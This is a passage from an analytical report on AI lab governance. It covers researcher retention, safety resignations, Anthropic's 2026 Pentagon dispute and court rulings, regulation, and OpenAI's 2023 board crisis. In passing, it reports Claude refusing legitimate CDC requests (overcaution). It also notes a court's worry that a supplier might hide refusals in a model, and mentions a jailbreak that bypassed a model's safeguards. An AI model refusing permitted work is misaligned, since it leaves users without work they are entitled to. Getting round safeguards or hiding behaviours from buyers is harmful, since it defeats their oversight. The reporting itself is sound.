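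A lab's age affects retention because people at an older lab have had time to collect their stock, build a reputation and get bored. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's most famous work on game-playing systems, left after nearly 13 years to found a company now valued at $5.1 billion. Hardly anyone at Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, has had the chance to do the same.

The quality of the research seems to explain a good deal of DeepMind's decline. As Google pushed the lab to improve its Gemini models, researchers who had joined for open-ended science had to work on products. DeepMind also made publishing harder and introduced a six-month embargo on some papers. It moved most of the scientists behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, to other projects. By August 2026, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the main AlphaFold2 paper had left. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel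 Prize for that work, joined Anthropic in June, and two of his colleagues soon followed.

This decline is hard to attribute to governance, because the same founders controlled Alphabet when DeepMind was hiring 12 people per departure and when it was hiring 2. Governance also doesn't easily explain where people went. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Researchers who wanted to escape founder control would be unlikely to choose Meta more often than OpenAI.

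That leaves the mission, which has certainly moved some people, including Jan Leike. But founders who hold all the votes can also offer a mission, as in Besley and Ghatak's model. Separating the effect of governance from that of the mission requires people to say that they joined, stayed or left because of who could overrule the executives.

### Testimony about governance

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to let them support Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which was then planning to end its nonprofit's control. They argued that this control had helped OpenAI recruit, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). Their brief described employees who had joined because of the company's commitments about its structure. According to Firstpost, executives regularly used the structure to attract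 staff. At a meeting in late 2020, Sam Altman reportedly called the nonprofit's oversight critical to putting safety ahead of short-term profit.

This supports the counter-thesis. OpenAI's managers evidently thought that an outside check would appeal to the people they wanted to hire, and some of those people later confirmed it. But the former employees were trying to preserve the nonprofit's control, so they had reason to stress its importance. They were also recalling decisions from years earlier, when they had heard about the structure and the mission together. The judge declined to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions.

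One of the twelve, Todor Markov, had moved to Anthropic by then. Fortune (2025) reported that in a separate declaration he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees. People who distrust their chief executive have the most to gain from a board that can remove that person. But they can also leave to work for a chief executive they trust, and then they may not care who elects the board.

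Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. The Next Web (2026) quotes her calling it "a governance concern first and foremost". She objected to how quickly OpenAI had made the decision, not to who controlled the board. An outside check could still have met her objection by forcing the company to take longer. A foundation already had power over OpenAI when she left, so its existence was not enough to reassure her.

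Job contracts could provide firmer evidence than recollections. A lab could promise that if it abolished its outside check, staff could leave at once and keep their unvested stock. If candidates accepted less pay for that clause, the pay they gave up would measure how much they valued the check. The wage experiments in other industries tested social missions and donations, which employers can offer much more easily.

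### Resignations at labs with outside checks

Both labs with outside checks lost safety staff in 2026. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within days of each other in February. In July, OpenAI announced the departure of one of its top safety and policy executives. Chang (2026) notes in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several people who had left earlier went to Anthropic.

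Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of model training. In a post on X that received more than 115 million views within days, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and gambling with people's lives. He left the industry.

His resignation cost him a lot of money, which makes his stated reasons easier to believe. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his stock there vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned stock in OpenAI.

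Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems. Anthropic's trustees could slow Anthropic down, but not OpenAI or Google, and a trust inside a private company still leaves the decision with a private company. Some of the people who care most about safety may therefore want a check that no single lab can offer.

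Other researchers share this fear but stay at their labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling AI far smarter than people. His reply suggests that trust in colleagues can keep a worried researcher at a lab despite little confidence in its plans.

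Founder-controlled labs lose people for similar reasons. That same September, Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google, both for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). We can't tell from headlines which lab loses more people this way, because Anthropic's reputation makes a resignation there bigger news. And if Anthropic loses about 7 of every 100 researchers a year, the few who publicly explain why they left are probably not typical of those who leave.

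### The break with the safety community

Anthropic drew most of its early employees from people who worked on AI safety or belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. If governance gives a lab an advantage in hiring, these people should value it most. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, many of them had turned against the company.

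Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a protest by more than 100 people, including Coxon, outside the company's headquarters on the day of the IPO. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a statement criticizing Anthropic's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who both work for the center, reported in *AISN #86* that the statement soon had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

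The critics mainly object to Anthropic building ever more powerful AI, which its trust was never meant to stop. The protesters wanted to ban AI systems from building more powerful ones on their own, but Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it did not automate AI research, according to Mowshowitz.

The break may not hurt Anthropic's hiring much. The company had more than 5,000 employees by November, far more than the safety community could have supplied, and many of its recent recruits are engineers and salespeople. But three former employees told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If fewer recruits care who can overrule the executives, the trust will do less to attract staff, even if its powers stay the same.

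### The cost of a promise that staff think is broken

A commitment that attracts employees can become a liability if they decide the company has broken it. Suppose 300 researchers each accept $100,000 a year less than a rival would pay because they believe a lab's safety promise. The lab saves $30 million a year. If it then drops the promise and 100 of them leave, replacing them costs $100 million, at $1 million each in recruitment, signing bonuses and lost work. The lab also loses the annual saving if the remaining researchers ask for the market rate.

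On these figures, the promise has to last about three years and four months to pay for itself. Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind lasted about two years and five months. Nobody knows how much pay its staff gave up for that promise, or how many left when it ended. Zeki's ratio of 22 to 1 is for 2025, before Anthropic dropped the promise, so it doesn't show how staff responded. Jumper and his colleagues joined a few months after the promise ended, which suggests that dropping it did not put off every leading scientist, though they came from protein research and may have had other priorities.

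The people who leave in this example are also the ones most likely to harm the lab when they go. A researcher who joined because of the lab's promise may tell the public why it failed, whereas one who joined for the money will probably leave quietly for a better offer. For example, OpenAI had told employees that nonprofit control was critical, and when it tried to end that control, former employees cited those statements against it in court.

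The prospect of such losses can make a promise more credible, because the company knows that breaking it will be expensive. But a lab as large as Anthropic can afford the $100 million loss in the example, which is less than a day's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate of about $185 million a day. Losing 100 replaceable people would not deter it from dropping a promise that was driving away important customers, but losing the few people who know how to train its next model might.

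### Researchers as an informal check

OpenAI employees used their influence openly in the autumn of 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that opposed strict AI rules, after some of the company's researchers had criticized it. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Employees say they helped bring about these changes. The company attributes its positions to the progress of its technology, and executives were also responding to public anger about AI.

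One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation if they want to keep top researchers. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei have made a similar argument, and this investor has money at stake. The investor's claim supports the business case for caution more than the case for trustees, since researchers can make the same demand of a founder with all the votes. Google employees have also signed public letters.

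In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. The signatories included senior leaders such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wanted governments to act because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later accepted the related idea of letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

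Staff pressure also causes problems for a company. People in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies alternated between opposing and supporting regulation, and one person close to the administration thought researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An official who negotiates with a lab's executives can't be sure that its scientists will accept the result.

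Unlike an outside board, researchers depend on the executives they are trying to restrain. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more hesitant to speak up. Unvested stock gives employees another reason to stay quiet, and Coxon was unusual in giving his up. Staff also do not always want more caution, as OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 when they helped bring Altman back.

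Executives can't fire Anthropic's trustees, but the trustees have little expertise in AI safety and learn about new models largely from reports that management writes. Researchers know much more about how the company tested a model and whether it skipped any steps, but executives can fire them. A lab that let researchers take concerns to its trustees without going through management would probably have a stronger check than either group could provide alone. This might also persuade a worried researcher to stay and complain instead of resigning.

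## Governments as customers and regulators

A lab can look for new customers and researchers, but it has only one home government. Officials buy AI, regulate it, and can stop other companies from dealing with a supplier. If outside checks led officials to trust a lab, it might win more contracts and face lighter scrutiny. Anthropic's relations with the US government in 2026 are the hardest test of that idea so far, and two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about them.

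### A defense contract with two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed history of the relationship. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

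Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used its models and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

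In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans.

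On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant making an exception to a general policy.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

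A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from defense work. Congress created this power because it was concerned about attacks on military networks, and the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026), Anthropic said the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two limits, but that it was still willing to negotiate. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the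 designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defense.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, completed a four-page justification afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

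OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". The Pentagon now had a better offer from a rival, like the buyer who leaves in the earlier bargaining example. But some employees of rival labs wanted Anthropic's terms. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers had asked their company for similar limits on military use of Gemini.

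### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on March 9, because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defense procurement statute, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | March 26: the judge blocked the measures | April 8: the judges let the designation stand during the case |
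| Main ruling | August 27: the measures were unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| What followed | Lin approved a permanent injunction | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Chambers' *The Department’s War with Anthropic* recounts that Lin, in her March order, called the president's directive a permanent debarment without any process. In August she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger, and agencies later discussed using its Mythos model in sensitive work.

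The appeals court in Washington gave officials more discretion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

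Both courts knew that Anthropic trains Claude and that nobody can fully explain how such a model works. Lin stressed the evidence that Anthropic cannot change a model once the military has it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version. Katsas was more concerned about what Anthropic might put into a model before delivering it. Lin has the better argument if tests can reliably find a hidden refusal to do certain work. Otherwise, the military has to rely on the supplier's good faith.

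Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it adds to contractors' uncertainty.

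Anthropic asked for the rehearing on October 13. It argued in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

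### Counting the losses and gains

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. Its ceiling of $200 million over two years is slightly more than the company's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear when the Pentagon ended its contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon canceled them after the designation, but government lawyers argued in California that it had not yet terminated them.

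The ban on contractors was the greater threat. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they stood in full, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company took in about $33 billion in the first three quarters, so even a loss of $3 billion would have been less than a tenth of that. Anthropic made these forecasts as the plaintiff, though the government did not rebut them.

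Some of the damage was immediate. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies cut off or suspended access within about a week.

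Lin's March injunction limited the harm after four weeks. By then, the government's lawyers had also retreated from Hegseth's announcement. According to Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it as a general tool for writing military software unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

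Anthropic also gained some customers. Around the time of the dispute, its app rose up Apple's download chart and the company had a record March among businesses that use Ramp, though part of that growth would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic gained this goodwill from consumers without any further losses.

Anthropic also gained an unusually broad group of allies. About 15 briefs filed with the Washington court in April supported the company, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Most had their own reasons for opposing the government's conduct, so their support is weak evidence of how much they trusted Anthropic's governance.

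Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's reputation and civilian business, but it did not restore the company's lost sales to the military. She wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, so even winning every appeal would not let Anthropic force the Pentagon to buy Claude.

### The absence of the trustees

Anthropic's trust had gained the right to elect a majority of the board in February 2026, the month of the ultimatum, but Lin's account of the undisputed facts doesn't mention the board or the trust. Amodei exchanged drafts with Michael, attended the meeting with Heck, and announced the refusal. Hegseth publicly attacked Amodei by name and complained about "unelected tech executives".

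That silence does not prove that the trustees did nothing. The case was about the government's conduct, so neither side had much reason to describe Anthropic's internal discussions. The trustees, one of whom runs a national security think tank, may have advised Amodei privately. Or they may have helped most by leaving him alone. The founders had no extra votes at the time, and a board that cared only about revenue might have ordered him to sign. Directors who had to balance profit against a public benefit were probably less likely to do so.

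Still, under the attribution test, the refusal doesn't count in the trust's favor. A founder with Amodei's views and a majority of the votes could also have refused, with even less risk of losing his job.

Amodei defended the limits by citing the technology's weaknesses and the company's values, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He did not use the trust as a bargaining device, though he could have said that he lacked the authority to drop the limits, as Schelling's house buyer does when the directors won't meet for months.

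If Amodei had claimed that the trustees constrained him, he would probably have made matters worse. Hegseth's main objection was that a private company might hold a veto over military operations, and the claim would have suggested that five more private citizens had a say. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the May hearing in Washington, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The trustees' power to replace directors who neglect safety may reassure a hospital, but to a military customer it means that a new board could add restrictions after the military has come to depend on the product.

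### The case against limits from a supplier

The government's argument starts from democratic accountability. Congress makes the law on weapons and surveillance, and voters can remove the officials who apply it. A company that forbids lawful uses replaces their judgment with its own, and nobody elected its executives or trustees. The same objection would apply to a supplier that wanted to push the military into uses the public opposed.

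There is also the practical argument that commanders under attack can't sensibly wait for a supplier to approve an exception to its limits. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of them. He also cited a comment by an Anthropic executive that seemed to question the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

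Limits can also prevent legitimate work by accident. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such a refusal might delay a disease researcher by a few days, but a similar one during a war could be far more serious.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed the only brief on the government's side. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

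Anthropic's best reply is that the law sometimes lags behind the technology, and that the company knows more than the Pentagon about where its models fail. An aircraft manufacturer can likewise warn against flying its planes in ice without claiming authority over the air force. This analogy works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, because whether Claude can reliably identify a target is a technical question. Anthropic has no special authority on how much the government should know about its citizens, which is a political question.

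Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted little that the military wanted to do. But the two sides could still have disagreed about what counts as human involvement, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to settle that question during an operation.

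The government therefore had good reason to buy from someone else, but much less reason to forbid a defense contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. An article in Lawfare makes a similar distinction, arguing that the government can drop a supplier without extraordinary powers. Hegseth had to state in his designation letter that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which ones the Pentagon had considered.

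A careful lab that sells to governments should expect to lose some customers over the limits it sets. In 2026, it could not easily have foreseen that such a customer would also try to stop others from buying.

### The export-control order

The second clash began days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Fable is a version of Mythos with guardrails. Anthropic had said in April that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly. The government cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access to both new models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying, but kept its older models available.

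According to Anthropic's statement, which Thompson quotes, the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the method exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, had apparently reported the problem.

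Senior Anthropic staff went to Washington to resolve what they called a misunderstanding. White House officials suggested that the company's leaders had been too casual about a legitimate security concern. The suspension was short, and by July businesses were paying for Fable again. Anthropic has since released two successors.

If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the order was much broader than the danger required, because it cut off law-abiding customers and left comparable models from other labs on sale. But officials had to judge quickly, and the company had told them how dangerous this kind of model could be and had argued for years that governments should be ready to intervene.

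That result complicates the claim that safety commitments ease dealings with governments. Officials who believe a lab's warnings may treat the lab as a responsible partner, as the claim assumes, but they can also respond by restricting the product. Trustees without stock would make the warnings more credible, and so might make such restrictions more likely, which could be good for public safety but would hardly benefit the lab commercially.

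Thompson asks why a company that wants government oversight would fight it. One answer is that Anthropic favors rules that apply to every lab and come with an explanation, while the June order named one company's products and gave almost no explanation. A lab that competes for customers loses more from a restriction that applies only to it than from a stricter rule that also applies to its rivals.

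### Treatment across the labs

Caution and outside checks do not appear to have brought Anthropic lighter scrutiny from the Federal Trade Commission. In October 2026, the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the commission wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

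The two labs that the commission publicly confirmed it had subpoenaed were the two with outside checks. They also have some of the most widely used AI products, which is a simpler reason for a consumer agency to begin with them. Still, the inquiry counts against the idea that an outside check makes a lab immune from investigation. OpenAI had agreed to supply the military, so its subpoena also makes it unlikely that the inquiry was only a continuation of the Pentagon dispute.

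The commission is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which makes detailed public promises risky because investigators can compare a company's published safety rules with its conduct. A company that says little is harder to accuse of deception. A lab that keeps its promises should have less to fear, but it still has to pay lawyers and collect documents to show that it kept them.

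Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that the company could face disproportionate regulatory action, after a president had banned its products and the government had suspended its best models. Such warnings are often weak evidence, because companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of. But after those actions, investors had good reason to treat Anthropic's politics as a business risk, whatever they thought of its trust.

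### What Europe offers companies that sign its code

The European Union takes a more orderly approach. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties for the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The European Commission promises companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty. It mainly checks whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine under the Act, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

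Signing the code could save a lab enough to be worthwhile, but too little to decide who wins the market. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so its largest possible fine would be about $2 billion. Suppose that a lab outside the code has a 5% chance of such a fine each year, and that signing halves the expected loss. Signing would then save the lab $50 million a year, plus any savings on lawyers.

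Labs without outside checks can also sign the code. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign agree to make someone responsible for overseeing serious risks, but an ordinary board committee can do this. A founder-controlled lab that follows the code gets the same treatment as Anthropic.

A lab that already had a safety framework presumably had less work to do before signing, but probably not much less, since the best framework in Stelling and colleagues' study scored only 35%.

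### California and New York

State laws in the US fit the race to the top more closely because they make some of the leading labs' voluntary practices mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

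New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar. It sets up an office to oversee developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its main duties were due to begin in January 2027, so most of any effect on competition is still to come.

Such laws can favor a lab that already has a framework. If compliance costs a prepared lab $5 million a year and an unprepared one $15 million, the prepared lab gains a $10 million annual advantage. But few leading labs were unprepared. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published frameworks before California passed SB 53, so the law mostly required them to keep doing what they already did. SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares the start-ups least able to afford them. This weakens David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic sought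 rules to hold back smaller rivals, at least for SB 53.

SB 53 probably matters more because it makes promises enforceable. California's attorney general can now seek a civil penalty from a large developer that does not follow its own framework, even if the founder holds all the votes. In 2025, only the company could enforce such a commitment.

State enforcement of every large lab's framework helps careful labs if it exposes careless ones. But it also gives customers less reason to prefer a lab with its own outside check, such as trustees. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes, so the publicity from a successful case would probably hurt a lab more than the fine.

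The law also lets companies weaken their promises. A developer that makes an important change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law would be much closer to checked governance if it required an outsider's consent to such changes.

### The same limits under different officials

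The administration that punished Anthropic for its limits had earlier signed an agreement with the company while both limits were in force. The Pentagon awarded the $200 million agreement in July 2025, six months into Trump's second term. Anthropic said that, apart from the negotiations over the limits, it had received only positive feedback from its government customers. The officials in charge later changed their policy, and Hegseth made the new policy formal in January 2026.

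Officials in the same government also disagreed. In April, while the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a security risk, White House officials discussed working with it on Mythos. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). In September, Michael wrote publicly that it still applied, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

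The General Services Administration, which buys technology for civilian agencies, reversed its position on Anthropic. In February it removed the company's models from its AI platform and declared that it stood with the president. In October 2026 it reached an agreement with Anthropic, within weeks of the ruling that upheld the Pentagon's designation. Lin's injunction had removed a legal obstacle for civilian agencies, but they still had to choose to buy the product.

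Mythos's ability to find software flaws explains this demand better than Anthropic's governance does. The trust was just as strong in March, when agencies were removing Claude, as in April, when some of them wanted the new model. Agencies would probably have shown the same interest in an equally capable model from a founder-controlled lab.

The value of a commitment therefore depends a good deal on who is in office, but less so where the law fixes the reward. An American procurement official can value a lab's caution one year and resent it the next, as studies of government purchasing outside AI would suggest. The European Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code for as long as the AI Act requires it. But the legal rewards are small, and every leading lab can get them. The large contracts depend on officials' discretion, and a lab can't change a binding commitment each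 time those officials change their minds.

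## Negotiations with investors, state authorities and rival labs

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei never said that the company's trustees limited what he could agree to, so the dispute doesn't show whether an outside check strengthens a lab in negotiations. OpenAI's history is a better test. Its board fired Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, and over the next two years investors, Microsoft and two state governments bargained over how much power the board would keep.

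### The board that fired Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through a subsidiary whose investors had no votes and could earn only a capped return. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". A majority of the nonprofit's six directors could remove the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On Friday, November 17, four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

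The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but named no particular lie or danger. Helen Toner, one of the four, gave examples in 2024, long after staff, customers and investors had taken sides. One was that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned that the board had fired Altman only minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to fire Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

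More than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic that weekend, looking for an alternative. OpenAI's board also approached Anthropic about a merger that would put Dario Amodei in charge, but he declined. Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to take Altman back.

The board lost, even though nobody had challenged its legal power in court, because most of OpenAI's value lay in people who could leave. Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so its offer to hire them made leaving easy. The directors then had to choose between a company led by Altman and a company with almost no staff. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But a collapse would have moved most of the researchers to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have restrained them.

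The board's silence made its position worse. Staff might have hesitated to sign the letter if they had known of a serious deception, but the directors gave them no reason to hesitate. OpenAI's directors acted without three things that a board needs when it expects to overrule a popular chief executive: an explanation it can publish, a successor the staff will accept, and some assurance that the main supplier will stay neutral.

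The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. Altman also accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused the firing and that his conduct had not required it. He then rejoined the board.

### What the crisis taught the other side

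Investors and customers could conclude that the board was willing to do something that threatened the whole company but could not make the decision last. Investors therefore faced the risk of a sudden crisis without having a dependable check.

The second lesson matters for bargaining. In the earlier example, a buyer valued an unrestricted deal with a lab at 9, a restricted deal at 7 and its best rival offer at 5. Suppose that the buyer can sign the restricted deal now, or refuse to sign unless the lab drops the restriction. If the outside check gives way, the buyer gets 9. If it holds, talks collapse and the buyer takes the rival's 5. When h is the probability that the check holds, applying pressure is worth

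9(1 − h) + 5h = 9 − 4h.

That is more than 7 whenever h is below 0.5, so the buyer will accept the restriction only if it thinks the check has at least an even chance of holding. If the rival offer is worth 6 instead of 5, the threshold rises to about 0.67, because the buyer now loses less if talks fail. Anyone who had watched a board reverse itself in five days had good reason to set h low.

Not every outside check deserves the same low value. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman, whom the staff supported, and kept their reasons to themselves. Directors who delayed one dangerous model, with the safety team's support and published test results, would be asking everyone to accept much less. The employees who threatened to resign over Altman's removal might even do the same if executives overruled that delay.

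### Funding that depended on a restructuring

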